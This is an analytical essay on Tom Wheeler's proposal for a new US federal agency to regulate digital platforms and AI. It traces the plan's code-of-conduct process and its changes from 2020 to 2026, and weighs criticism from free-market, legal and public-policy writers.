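# Criticism of Tom Wheeler's proposal for a new digital and AI agency

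## What did Wheeler propose?

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman and author who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. Earlier he was one of the communications industry's chief lobbyists in Washington, running the cable companies' trade association from 1979 to 1984 and the wireless carriers' from 1992 to 2004. He also started or helped to start several cable, wireless and video companies. He is the only person in both the cable and the wireless halls of fame, according to *Tom Wheeler*, his profile on the website of Brookings, the think tank where he is a visiting fellow.

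Since 2020 Wheeler has argued that Congress should create a federal agency to oversee large digital platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Since 2023 he has argued that such an agency should also oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Free-market writers expect the agency to slow innovation and overreach, and others doubt that it would be more competent than existing regulators. Some critics, on the left as well as the right, fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Wheeler's years as a lobbyist are relevant to this concern.

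### The 2020 plan

Wheeler designed the agency with Phil Verveer, an antitrust lawyer who had advised him at the FCC, and Gene Kimmelman, a longtime consumer advocate. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020), their discussion paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, named it the Digital Platform Agency (DPA). They argued that existing law acts too late. Antitrust, the law against monopolization and other restraints of competition, works case by case through the courts. They cited a case against American Express that began with a government complaint in October 2010 and ended in the Supreme Court in June 2018, a pace they considered far too slow for a digital market. They wanted rules that apply before harm occurs, with antitrust continuing alongside.

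The president would appoint three commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, for staggered five-year terms. No more than two could belong to the same party, and one would serve as chairman and run the agency. The commissioners and staff should have "digital DNA", meaning that they come from the digital economy and understand it. The agency could subpoena documents and testimony, penalize anyone who gave it inaccurate information, and use its own AI to follow what the platforms do.

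Wheeler would base the new agency's oversight on two duties from the common law, the body of law that judges have built up over centuries. The duty of care requires a company to identify and reduce the harm its product may do. In the 19th century, for instance, railroads had to anticipate that hot cinders from their smokestacks could set fire to nearby barns. The duty to deal requires a firm that controls an essential service to give others access to it on fair terms. A ferry operator, for example, had to carry everyone who wanted to cross the river. The second appendix to *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* translates the duty to deal for digital platforms into interfaces that rival services can connect to, data that users can take with them, and limits on platforms favoring their own products. The nearest model is a 2003 FCC rule that let mobile customers keep their phone numbers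 when they changed carriers.

The duty to deal would apply only to companies that are systemically important because they are economically dominant or essential. The agency would set the criteria. One sign would be "bottleneck power", which a platform has when consumers mostly rely on it alone, so other firms can reach them only at prohibitive cost. The duty of care would protect values that other laws leave unprotected, chiefly privacy and the security of personal information. The agency was to avoid burdening small companies needlessly. The practical scope of these provisions is disputed.

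Existing regulators would keep their current roles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would continue to enforce antitrust and consumer protection law, and the DPA would advise it on digital cases. The DPA would also monitor whether systemically important firms obeyed court orders.

Wheeler and his co-authors mainly wanted to change the method of regulation. They called their approach "risk management" and contrasted it with how American agencies had regulated utilities, by overseeing costs and prices, prescribing technical standards and often requiring advance approval. The DPA would instead identify a risk to consumers or competition and require a result, without dictating how the company operates to achieve it. They wrote that the common law duties address the "what" of market effects and not the "how".

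### How a code would come about

A duty of care is too general to specify what a company must do, so the 2020 plan adds detail through codes of conduct. These are rules on company behavior that become binding once the agency approves them. A Code Council would draft them. Half its members would represent industry and half the public, all with proven expertise. They would serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats turning over each year, and the chair would alternate annually between an industry member and a public member. The Council would meet at least monthly, debate in public and use the agency's staff, but it would have no regulatory power of its own.

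The third appendix to *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* lays down the procedure:

1. *Initiation.* The public or the industry can petition for a code, the Council can vote to seek one, or the agency can act on its own motion. The agency then votes to start a consultation.
2. *Expert phase.* The Council has at most six months to examine the issue, assemble its own factual record and, if possible, propose a code. Any interested party can make a submission, which the public can read.
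3. *Recommendation.* Within the same six months the Council sends its recommendation to the agency, with supporting material and, where appropriate, minority reports from members who disagree.
4. *Public review.* The agency takes public comments on the recommendation for at most three months, and discloses them.
5. *Agency review.* The agency considers the recommendation together with the comments.
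6. *Decision.* By majority vote the agency adopts the code, rejects it or amends it line by line. Whichever it does, it must publish its reasons.

The stated time limits add up to nine months, but the appendix sets no deadline for the agency's review and vote, so a code could take longer.

The agency could open a proceeding and write rules by majority vote without waiting for the Council. It would publish its proposal, accept comments from the Council and others for up to six months, and wait at least six months before adopting any rule, except in urgent circumstances. Wheeler and his co-authors described this power as a backstop in case the cooperative process failed and as an incentive, because companies are more likely to agree to a code if they know the agency can act without them.

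The agency's enforcement powers would be more conventional. It could prosecute violations of its founding statute and its own rules, issue injunctions (orders to stop or to do something) and levy fines. People who claimed that a violation had harmed them would have a private right of action, meaning they could bring a case themselves. They could file in federal court or with the agency, within three years of the alleged violation.

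The paper names no maximum fine and does not list the companies the plan would cover. It deliberately discusses concepts instead of drafting statutory language, and it anticipates revisions to the plan as technology and politics change.

### The version for AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an April 2023 opinion piece, Wheeler (2023) presented AI as another reason for a digital agency, contrasting the "torrid pace" of the technology with the "torpid processes" for protecting the public from its effects. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, published by Brookings in June 2023, set out a fuller plan.

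Wheeler divided AI's harms into three types. AI can make old abuses such as fraud and discrimination easier and more frequent, but existing statutes cover those. It can also worsen problems that Congress had not addressed since the rise of the platforms, among them the loss of privacy, concentrated markets and misinformation. And it will bring harms that nobody has foreseen. He intended the new agency mainly for problems that existing law does not cover. Its requirements would vary with the risk, so AI in a video game would face different rules from AI that could endanger critical infrastructure.

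Under the 2023 plan, the agency first identifies an issue and sets a timeline. It then presents a detailed report on the behavior at fault and possible remedies, which Wheeler called the "prosecutor's brief". In response, a group of experts from industry, civil society and government, including the agency itself, drafts a code. The group submits its draft by the deadline, and the agency can approve it or edit it line by line. An approved code becomes enforceable policy. Afterwards, an advisory group from industry, universities and civil society tracks the results and looks for new problems, which can restart the process. Wheeler compared this process to how telecommunications companies agree on technical standards for each generation of mobile phone networks. He also named finance and electricity as sectors where regulators already oversee rules written with industry.

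Wheeler's 2023 proposal differs from the 2020 one in several ways. The Code Council was to build its own factual record, whereas the 2023 drafters would start from a case the agency had already made against the behavior in question. The permanent Council was to be split evenly between industry and the public. Wheeler replaced it with a broader group that includes government officials, with no fixed proportions. The agency now sets the timetable each time, which replaces the limits of six and three months. The 2023 list has no separate period for public comment, but it adds the continuing review, which the 2020 procedure lacked.

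Wheeler also kept the duty of care as a principle, added transparency, safety and responsibility, and left out the duty to deal. He did not mention commissioners, fines, private lawsuits or a power to write rules without the drafting group. He was writing a policy essay rather than a detailed plan, so these omissions do not necessarily mean that he had abandoned the earlier provisions.

Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024) asked Wheeler about the plan a year later in a podcast interview, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*. He said that AI had made the need for agile regulation more urgent but had not changed the argument for it. He added that the agency should lend its expertise to other regulators, who would still handle AI in their own fields, such as road safety and medical devices.

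### Why not license AI developers?

The June 2023 essay was partly a response to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On May 16, 2023, Altman had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the country needed a new agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the license of a company that did not meet safety standards. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed something similar.

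Wheeler agreed with them about the agency but had doubts about the license. The federal government licenses many things, from radio spectrum to nuclear reactors, and he had run an agency that did so. He objected in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* that a license strengthens whoever already holds one. A newcomer must bear the cost of getting a license before it can compete, and must win over the licensing authority before it can win over customers. Large companies can use their political influence on that authority. He compared the effect to building a moat around a castle and pulling up the drawbridge, and found it unsurprising that the leading AI companies liked the idea. He wrote that some form of licensing might have a role but could not be the whole answer.

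His position is consistent with the 2020 paper, which called prior approval unsuitable for fast-moving digital technology. Unlike a license, which a company needs before it can enter the market, a code binds companies already in it.

### From *Techlash* to 2026

Wheeler brought the argument to a wider audience in his book *Techlash*, published in October 2023. It compares the present with the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, when industrial magnates set the rules of the economy until the government stepped in. Publishers Weekly's review highlights the book's charge that lax regulation has let the largest technology companies become "pseudo-governments".

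By then Congress had a similar bill. Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado first introduced a Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022, and on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman's testimony, he and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a new version. It would have created a commission to oversee digital technology, including AI, and Wheeler praised its agile, risk-based approach. The bill lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025. The agency was still only a proposal in March 2026, when *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) counted more than 20 papers, books, bills and other works that propose such an agency or analyze the proposals.

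Wheeler continued to argue for a new agency, with more emphasis on market power. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported his warning at a December 2025 panel that three companies control two-thirds of the computing power for AI. His February 2026 plan, in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), has two steps, both under an independent expert agency. First, companies that control essential inputs, such as computing power and AI models, would have to offer them to others on fair and non-discriminatory terms, subject to national security and safety. This effectively restores the duty to deal. The second step would cover safety audits, consumer and civil rights protection, and antitrust enforcement. Wheeler puts it second because, he argues, nobody can audit a system without access to it.

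In March 2026 the White House published a framework of recommendations to Congress on AI. Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, replied in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that the White House framework ignored the question of who controls the technology. They called for "an expert federal agency" to set expectations for company behavior. Neither essay describes how the agency would write its rules or mentions codes of conduct.

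In September, Wheeler (2026) argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for oversight that would direct AI companies' decisions toward the public interest. In October, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's accord with AI companies let them define the scope of their own oversight. The accord was apparently the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary document. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step.

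Wheeler looks to the EU for a working model. "I think we have a lot to learn from the EU," he told McCarthy (2026), in *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, in November. In the 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues, he had said the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act appealed to him because they state how companies should behave in the market and require companies to show how they are meeting those expectations.

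## Would the agency slow innovation and reach too far?

Free-market critics responded to the plan within weeks. On September 10, 2020, RealClearPolicy published *No New Tech Bureaucracy*, in which Adam Thierer and Trace Mitchell of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, attacked the plan by name. They argued that the DPA would do damage while addressing a problem that markets already solve.

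Thierer and Mitchell's main evidence is turnover among leading companies. Facebook overtook Myspace, which had overtaken Friendster, and Google overtook Yahoo, which had overtaken AOL. Antitrust regulators once investigated the video rental chain Blockbuster, which soon collapsed anyway when Netflix and others offered something better. Thierer and Mitchell also argued against the 2020 paper using its own statistic that 52 percent of the Fortune 500 companies of 2000 no longer existed. By 2019, Apple, Amazon and Alphabet had replaced companies like GE and ExxonMobil among the most valuable in the world.

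That statistic is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows digital companies displacing industrial ones, which nobody disputes. The article's examples of Uber against taxis and Airbnb against hotels show the same thing. Only the search and social media examples show one platform replacing another, and those were old by 2020.

Thierer and Mitchell also defended permissionless innovation, the principle that companies may launch new products without prior approval and that the law deals with any harms afterwards. They compared preventive rules to a red light that stays on until an entrepreneur has permission slips from several agencies. They cited Europe as a warning, writing that EU rules had "decimated European entrepreneurs", but gave no figures.

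### Would innovators have to ask permission?

Wheeler and colleagues had already addressed the slogan in their 2020 paper, writing that "no one has proposed policies that require the granting of permission to innovate". They were responding to lobbying by technology companies, since Thierer and Mitchell's article had not yet appeared. The text supports them on this narrow point, because nothing in the code procedure requires a company to get approval for a product before launch.

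A general duty of care could still slow innovation, though less than a requirement to get approval would. A company designing a new feature would have to guess whether it breached the duty, and a cautious one might consult the agency first even though no rule required it. In *Appendix 3* (2020), Wheeler and his co-authors observed that companies call detailed rules rigid and broad rules uncertain, and that accepting both objections would mean having no regulation at all. That is a fair point about the lobbying, but it does not show that the uncertainty would be a small burden on companies.

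Wheeler did not deny that regulation can slow innovation. He discussed the problem in a September 2020 Brookings webinar, *Could a New Digital Platform Agency Protect Consumers from Big Tech?*, with his co-authors and two former Justice Department antitrust officials. He said he had heard about "innovation and investment" all the time at the FCC. He and his co-authors had concluded that the rigid, slow rules of the industrial era are what harm innovation, so they proposed codes.

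One of the former officials, Leslie Overton, whose law firm represented Google, was unconvinced. She pointed to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines. The government eventually abolished both. In the 1960s Brookings itself estimated that the commission's rules cost consumers at least $500 million a year. The 2020 paper cites the same commission as a precedent for creating a new agency. Wheeler replied to Overton by asking about the unintended consequences of doing nothing. The other former official, the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, who consulted for Apple and Amazon, said a fair comparison must count the errors of both regulating and not regulating. She argued that a common standard ends competition over whatever it standardizes but lets in new firms that can compete on everything else.

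Unlike the railroad and airline regulators, which controlled prices, the DPA was supposed to stay out of pricing, but it might not have been able to. Verveer admitted in the Brookings webinar that rules on access eventually lead to disputes about who pays how much. He hoped the agency would step in only in "aggravated circumstances". Kimmelman preferred arbitration, which Congress had required in cable television, but conceded that it had not worked as well as it should.

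The paper's best example of a successful access rule raises a similar difficulty. In 2016 the UK's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to fund a body that would set common technical interfaces, so that customers could have their data sent to rival services. *Appendix 3* reports that in the year after the interfaces became widely usable, just under 200 outside providers won authorization and 70 were operating. Another 90 banks followed the practices voluntarily. So a mandate can bring in new firms, which Thierer and Mitchell don't allow for. But a parallel EU rule specified what banks had to do and not how, and Wheeler and his co-authors blame that for the lack of common standards there. By their own account, opening this market took the kind of technical detail that the DPA was meant to avoid, and the duty to deal would probably require a lot of it too.

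### Thierer on AI

Thierer later moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and made the same argument about AI, mostly against plans other than Wheeler's. In June 2023, he and Neil Chilson responded to the Senate hearing at which Altman had proposed licenses. Their R Street article, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, opposed both licensing for powerful AI systems and a new bureaucracy to enforce it. Thierer's letter to the editor, *A Bipartisan Plan to Limit Big Tech*, objected to the "licensing and policing" regulator that Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren had proposed. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported two more of his objections, that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance and that China was unlikely to follow the same rules.

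The criticism of a new bureaucracy applies to Wheeler's proposal, but the criticism of licensing does not, since he called a license inherently anti-competitive in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2024) criticized President Biden's executive order on AI. He also advised Congress against "an entirely new regulatory superstructure", an objection that also applies to Wheeler's proposal.

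Thierer's alternative looks a lot like Wheeler's method. He wants a flexible, risk-based framework, with standards that emerge from continuing negotiation among companies, officials and other interested groups. He wants policy to address what AI systems do, not how developers build them. But he wants the negotiation to produce best practices without preemptive mandates, whereas Wheeler wants it to produce a code that the agency can enforce. Overton also asked in the webinar whether a voluntary code would be enough. *Appendix 3* had given a reason to doubt it, based on a voluntary consumer code that one of its authors helped set up in the wireless industry. Every participant had a veto over the contents. Years later, when that author had become a regulator and asked for an addition, most companies adopted it but some did not.

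In May 2025, Thierer turned his criticism to the states, whose legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws and described an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. Wheeler and his co-authors had made a similar complaint in 2020 about state rules breaking up a national market, though they did not say that the DPA's rules would override state law.

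Thierer supported the European comparison in his 2024 testimony by saying that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was difficult to name any from Europe. The gap is real, but regulation is only one possible cause, and most of the rules he criticizes came after the gap opened. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 and the main obligations of its Digital Markets Act in 2024. Europe did have a weaker data protection law from 1995, so the earlier period doesn't show how its companies would have done without regulation. Thierer and Mitchell were nonetheless right about the direction of Wheeler's thinking, as he has since praised the EU's digital laws.

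### Could anyone still unseat Facebook?

Overton put the turnover argument to Wheeler directly, suggesting that dominance on the internet does not last if a student in a dorm room could bring down Myspace. Wheeler told her she was "engaging in a little revisionist history". He said Facebook had won with a better product, before advertisers came to pay for access to precisely chosen people. Facebook now had a third of the world on its platform and kept the data to itself, so a newcomer could sign up 100 million people and still be unable to deliver what advertisers buy. Scott Morton added that nobody would join an email service that could not reach other people's email, and that social networks protect themselves in the same way. She thought it telling that defenders of the market had to go back a decade for an example.

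In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, for monopolizing "personal social networking", partly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. On November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved a current monopoly, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* describes a landscape that had "changed markedly" in five years. According to passages quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, feeds of friends' posts had given way to short videos, recommended by AI, from people the user may not know. Meta therefore competes with TikTok and YouTube. The evidence included field experiments, platform outages and India's ban on TikTok, according to Kellogg Hansen (2025). Outages and bans show where people go when an app disappears.

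The ruling counts against Wheeler's prediction. TikTok won a mass audience despite Facebook's data. It avoided the barrier because a feed of strangers' videos is entertaining even if none of the user's friends have joined. The email comparison does not apply to that kind of rival, and TikTok was already in the American market when Wheeler and Scott Morton spoke.

The ruling only partly supports Thierer and Mitchell, however. Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn't “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* points out that the legal question was whether Meta has market power now. Boasberg allowed that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2020, so the ruling does not show that Wheeler misdescribed the market of that year. Meta's challengers also had large companies behind them. Google owns YouTube, and ByteDance, a large Chinese technology company, developed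 TikTok. Sylhet Mirror's *Meta wins major antitrust case* (2025) contrasts the ruling with other courts' earlier findings that Google illegally monopolized search and digital advertising. Google was the last company on Thierer and Mitchell's 2020 list of search companies, and it still dominated search when those courts ruled.

Both sides can cite the length of the case. It lasted nearly five years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts*, and that kind of delay led Wheeler and his co-authors to propose an agency. By the end, the market described in the FTC's complaint no longer existed. But a regulator would have faced the same changing market. A code written in 2021 to connect rival social networks would probably have dealt with friends' posts, just as users were turning to video. Wheeler conceded the general problem in his February 2026 Brookings essay, where he wrote that lawmakers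 tend to define tomorrow by what they know today. He expects codes to adapt faster than statutes, which is plausible but can't be checked without an agency.

OpenAI and Anthropic are mixed evidence for turnover. Neither had a mass consumer product in 2020. ChatGPT then became the most rapidly adopted digital technology in history, as Thierer told the House subcommittee, and no regulator had opened the market for it. But both companies grew with money and computing power from the firms they might have displaced. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and ran its models in Microsoft data centers, and Amazon and Google did much the same for Anthropic. Because a newcomer needed an incumbent's help to build a rival product at this scale, Wheeler's duty to deal has a purpose in AI even if he was wrong about Facebook. A critic could fairly answer that the incumbents helped voluntarily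 because it was in their interest, and that a duty to deal matters only when they refuse.

### Is the mandate too broad?

The most detailed legal criticism came from Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank. *A Poor Case for a “Digital Platform Agency”* (Spiwak, 2021) argued that the agency would have "broad and unchecked" powers over the whole internet economy. Most of his points concern provisions in the second appendix to *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*, and the text supports some of them better than others.

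Spiwak objected that the agency, not Congress, would decide which companies are systemically important, which he called "an invitation for mischief". The proposal does give the agency that power. He saw only one limit on it, that a company must control a bottleneck, and he considered that limit weak. It is even weaker than he thought, because Appendix 2 presents bottleneck power as an example of systemic importance, not a requirement. The appendix also borrows from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, the idea that an important company "need not be massive" if its failure could cripple the system around it. This is an awkward model because Dodd-Frank dealt with the effects of bank failures, while the DPA would deal with the conduct of successful platforms.

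The agency would not be "unchecked," however. Spiwak himself noted that it would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies challenge an agency's decisions in court. Courts sometimes side with the company. In 2016, a federal judge struck down the government's designation of the insurer MetLife as systemically important under Dodd-Frank.

Spiwak also warned that the test could cover internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast. He traced the paper's idea of a gatekeeper to the FCC's 2015 net neutrality order, adopted under Wheeler, which had called such providers gatekeepers. The appendix takes its definitions from two reports on digital platforms, one from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center and one for the British government. Even so, a provider could meet the definition, because most households use one home broadband provider and other companies can reach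 them at home only through it. Spiwak insisted that Wheeler and his colleagues "unquestionably" meant to include internet providers. That is doubtful, because they write throughout about platforms and tell the DPA not to duplicate the work of regulators such as the FCC. A statute would need to exclude internet providers explicitly to settle the question.

Spiwak is right about current antitrust law on the duty to deal. He quoted a 2020 appeals court decision, *FTC v. Qualcomm*, which recognizes one narrow exception to the rule that companies may choose their business partners. The exception applies only if a company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, had no conceivable reason for ending it except to exclude competition, and already sells the product to similar customers. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said the case that created this exception was at or near the outer limit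 of antitrust liability. Spiwak accused Wheeler and his co-authors of refusing to acknowledge that the law had changed, and called their appeal to the common law "highly disingenuous".

This accusation is unfair. The 2020 paper discusses *Trinko* at some length, says the majority clearly thought forced sharing was a bad idea, and predicts that today's justices would agree. Appendix 2 says antitrust law adopts the duty to deal "only sparingly" and recommends that Congress enact it for that reason. *Trinko* and *Qualcomm* also interpret the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, while the paper's examples of ferry operators and tavern keepers come from the older common law on businesses that had to serve everyone.

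The main disagreement is over whether Congress should go further than the courts. One objection in *Trinko* is that judges make poor central planners, though an expert agency might do better. Another is that companies invest less when they must share the results with rivals, and an agency would not solve that problem. Spiwak also complained that the paper never explains how the duty would work in practice. The paper does list tools, such as common interfaces and portable data. It also quotes an economist's warning that someone would have to decide which data to share, how often and at what price, but it leaves those decisions to the agency.

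Spiwak's last objection is to the private lawsuits allowed in the paper's third appendix. If a platform shut out a company whose claim would fail under *Trinko*, the company could sue under the new statute instead. Spiwak concluded that such suits would "essentially supersede" antitrust for refusals to deal and bring a "tsunami of litigation". Antitrust law would remain in force, but few plaintiffs would choose the harder route for this type of claim. The provision also conflicts with the paper's own reasoning. Wheeler and his co-authors wanted an agency partly because generalist judges are bad at supervising access, yet they would let every complainant choose a federal court. Wheeler's 2023 plan for AI does not mention private suits, and excluding them for the duty to deal would answer much of this criticism.

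### A mid-sized AI developer

Suppose a company with 300 employees trains its own AI model, rents computing power from a big cloud provider, offers a chatbot to the public, and sells the model to software firms. Would the 2020 plan cover it?

To fall under the agency's authority, an AI company would first have to count as a digital platform, which the paper does not define. Appendix 2 covers "all digital platform activities", including social media and e-commerce. A public chatbot that collects personal data could plausibly qualify. A company that sold only to other businesses would be a less clear case, because the paper elsewhere describes the agency's field as consumer-facing. The 2023 version removes most of this doubt by naming AI directly.

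If the company is covered, the duty of care applies at any size. The appendix's discussion of personal data refers to "digital platforms of all sizes." The company would have to look for and reduce privacy and security risks in its design, and let users move their data elsewhere and have the original deleted. Under the proposal, the agency should avoid burdening small companies unnecessarily, but the paper sets no revenue or user threshold below which a company could be sure the agency would not regulate it.

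The duty to deal probably would not apply. People can use several chatbots at once, so the company is not a bottleneck between other firms and its customers. That could change if the model became standard in, say, the record systems of most American hospitals and took years to replace. The company would still have 300 employees, but its failure might disrupt everything built on the model, and under the Dodd-Frank comparison the agency could call it systemically important. Until then, the company would be more likely to benefit from the duty to deal than to be bound by it, because the agency could require a dominant cloud provider to rent it computing power on fair terms.

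## Would a new agency do better than the regulators that exist?

Other critics asked why a new agency would do better than the existing ones, even if platforms do need more rules. The economist George Ford raised this objection to Wheeler's plan and three similar ones in *Beware of Calls for a New Digital Regulator*, published in February 2021. Ford works at the Phoenix Center, the think tank that Spiwak runs.

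Ford observed that the reformers wanted a regulator that was fast, technically competent and free of political pressure, while complaining that existing regulators were none of these things. Wheeler had called the current model rigid and its culture bureaucratic, but his agency would have the same kind of appointed, party-balanced commission as the agencies he criticized. The main difference left was "digital DNA", which Ford likened to "a sprinkle of pixie dust". He asked why, if choosing leaders for their qualifications can fix regulation, every agency shouldn't do it.

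### What "digital DNA" would add

In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*, Wheeler and his co-authors proposed an agency that would hire computer scientists and have commissioners with experience managing digital businesses or doing similar work. Presidents often appoint former congressional staffers to commissions, but under this plan those staffers would also need digital experience from outside Congress.

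None of this binds a president. Verveer, one of the plan's designers, called a technocratic agency an "aspiration" in the Brookings webinar, five months before Ford wrote. He said only time would tell whether it was achievable. Spiwak expected fundraising, party favors and industry pressure to decide the appointments, as they do elsewhere, and pointed out that no law stops a president from choosing experts now.

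Congress could make digital expertise a legal qualification for the new agency's leaders. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. But in May 2025 the Trump administration put an acting head in charge who had no background in the field. A legal requirement would therefore help only if the president nominated someone instead of relying on an acting head.

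Wheeler and his co-authors relied more on the argument that old statutes and court decisions constrain the existing agencies. They wrote that even good staff work within procedures and precedents from another era. Wheeler said in the webinar that this had been his experience at the FCC. Ford's essay does not really address this argument. New commissioners at the FTC would inherit its case law, while the DPA would start with none.

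The advantage would fade, however. Spiwak predicted that precedent and bureaucratic habit would build up at the DPA too, and the FCC's history supports his prediction. Wheeler and his co-authors cited the FCC as a successful specialist agency, which Congress created in 1934 because communications required skills that the Interstate Commerce Commission lacked. But by 2013 the FCC's chairman was complaining about its outdated rules. A new agency might still be worth creating if its advantage lasted 20 years, but Wheeler would need to explain how the DPA would avoid becoming outdated in the same way.

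### Could the FTC do the job?

Spiwak proposed that if the Code Council drafts the rules and the new agency mostly reviews them, the FTC could supervise the Council and enforce the codes at lower cost, using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices.

Someone in the webinar audience had already suggested something close to this. Kimmelman answered that the FTC had tried to organize codes and had often failed, mainly for lack of "a big stick". It had many other duties, from funeral homes to robocalls, and little power to make rules. Spiwak replied that the FTC has several big sticks, such as referring crimes to the Justice Department. A referral is little use against a platform that breaks a code on data sharing, because that would rarely be a crime. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken an existing rule or order. In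 April 2021, six weeks after Spiwak's paper, the Supreme Court unanimously took away the FTC's main method of recovering money for consumers.

But Congress could fill these gaps in the FTC's statute with less effort than creating an agency would take. Verveer agreed that reforming an existing agency was "certainly possible". Kimmelman said it could work if Congress supplied the powers and the money. Their remaining objection was that an old agency's culture resists a new approach.

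The British evidence in their own paper counts against that objection. The banking reform they admired came from the Competition and Markets Authority, a general competition regulator. *Appendix 3* also records that the British government planned to put its new Digital Markets Unit inside that authority. The authority was only a few years old, formed by merging two older bodies, so it may have had fewer old habits to overcome than the FTC. Still, the closest foreign model for the DPA's codes was a new unit inside an existing agency, under a new statute.

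In RealClearPolicy, Thierer and Mitchell objected that the duty to deal would make the DPA duplicate existing regulators: "In other words, it will have antitrust powers!" They also asked why nobody proposed closing or shrinking the older agencies first, if those agencies were unsuited to the job.

The critics are right that the powers overlap. If a platform favored its own products over its rivals', the FTC or the Justice Department could sue under antitrust law while the DPA enforced a code against the same conduct. The DPA would also join existing agencies in reviewing mergers. Overlap is sometimes useful, as Kimmelman argued, citing the case that broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly. While the Justice Department litigated, the FCC worked out how rival networks and equipment would connect.

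A new agency could also weaken antitrust enforcement, a risk that Thierer and Mitchell did not mention. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court reasoned that antitrust adds little where a regulator already polices competition, even though the telecommunications statute at issue expressly preserved antitrust law. Wheeler and his co-authors wanted the DPA to work alongside antitrust, but a platform facing an antitrust suit could cite the new agency as a reason for the court to hold back.

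### Technical skill in every agency

Tim O'Brien, who teaches public policy at the University of Washington, argued against a new agency in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?* (2022). He was writing about proposals for an "FDA for algorithms" and did not mention Wheeler. He argued that there is no longer a separate technology sector for a digital agency to regulate, because Amazon sells health care and makes films, and banks rely on algorithms to make decisions. He wanted Congress to fund technical staff at the agencies that already have expertise in particular industries.

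O'Brien's main example is a March 2018 crash in which an Uber automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents, found that the car's software could not correctly recognize a pedestrian outside a marked crosswalk. He asked what a digital agency would have added, and whether it would have led the inquiry or assisted.

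This case is a good example of an old agency learning a new technology. But the board only investigates and recommends, so the case does not show that existing regulators would act on what they learn. Cars also already have a safety regulator, and Wheeler would leave AI in cars to it. Problems that no such regulator covers, such as a social network's control of personal data, are harder cases. O'Brien's plan leaves most of them to the FTC, and he supported giving it a new technology bureau.

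O'Brien is more persuasive on the burden of coordination. Every agency that deals with the DPA would have to spend staff time coordinating with it, and would still need its own experts to understand the advice. He acknowledged that the usual shortcut, an outside advisory committee, is flawed because many members work for companies that the agency regulates.

Some people who know the existing agencies well prefer a new one. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, told a Washington conference in February 2026 that the government was "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and needed another agency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026), Levin and the other panelists thought the FCC or FTC might manage the task but that a narrower agency would protect consumers better.

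### A national agency for global networks

The Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, published *Why a well-intended ‘Digital Platform Agency’ may not fit* (2020) within weeks of Wheeler's plan. The Council agreed that industrial-era rules were inadequate but called the plan a "nation-state focused proposal" better suited to the 20th century. It also doubted that one federal agency could serve both California and Texas, whose residents want different things from platforms. It suggested listening tours, public disclosure of how platforms work, and data trusts, which give people a say in how data about them is used.

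Wheeler answered in a March 2021 profile in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the agency would let the United States lead the world. The 2020 paper argues that without American rules, American companies follow foreign ones, which may happen to favor foreign firms. The Council also thought the differences among states that Wheeler and his co-authors had complained about reflected local preferences worth respecting.

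One of the Council's own examples supports Wheeler's case. The Council cited the EU's data protection law as suited to a networked world because it protects people's data wherever companies hold it. But that law came from one jurisdiction, and national authorities enforce it. It reaches abroad because the European market is large, and an American agency would have similar leverage. The US would find it harder to claim leadership now than in 2021, however, because the EU's platform laws are already in force. Companies operating in both places would have to follow those laws as well as an American code.

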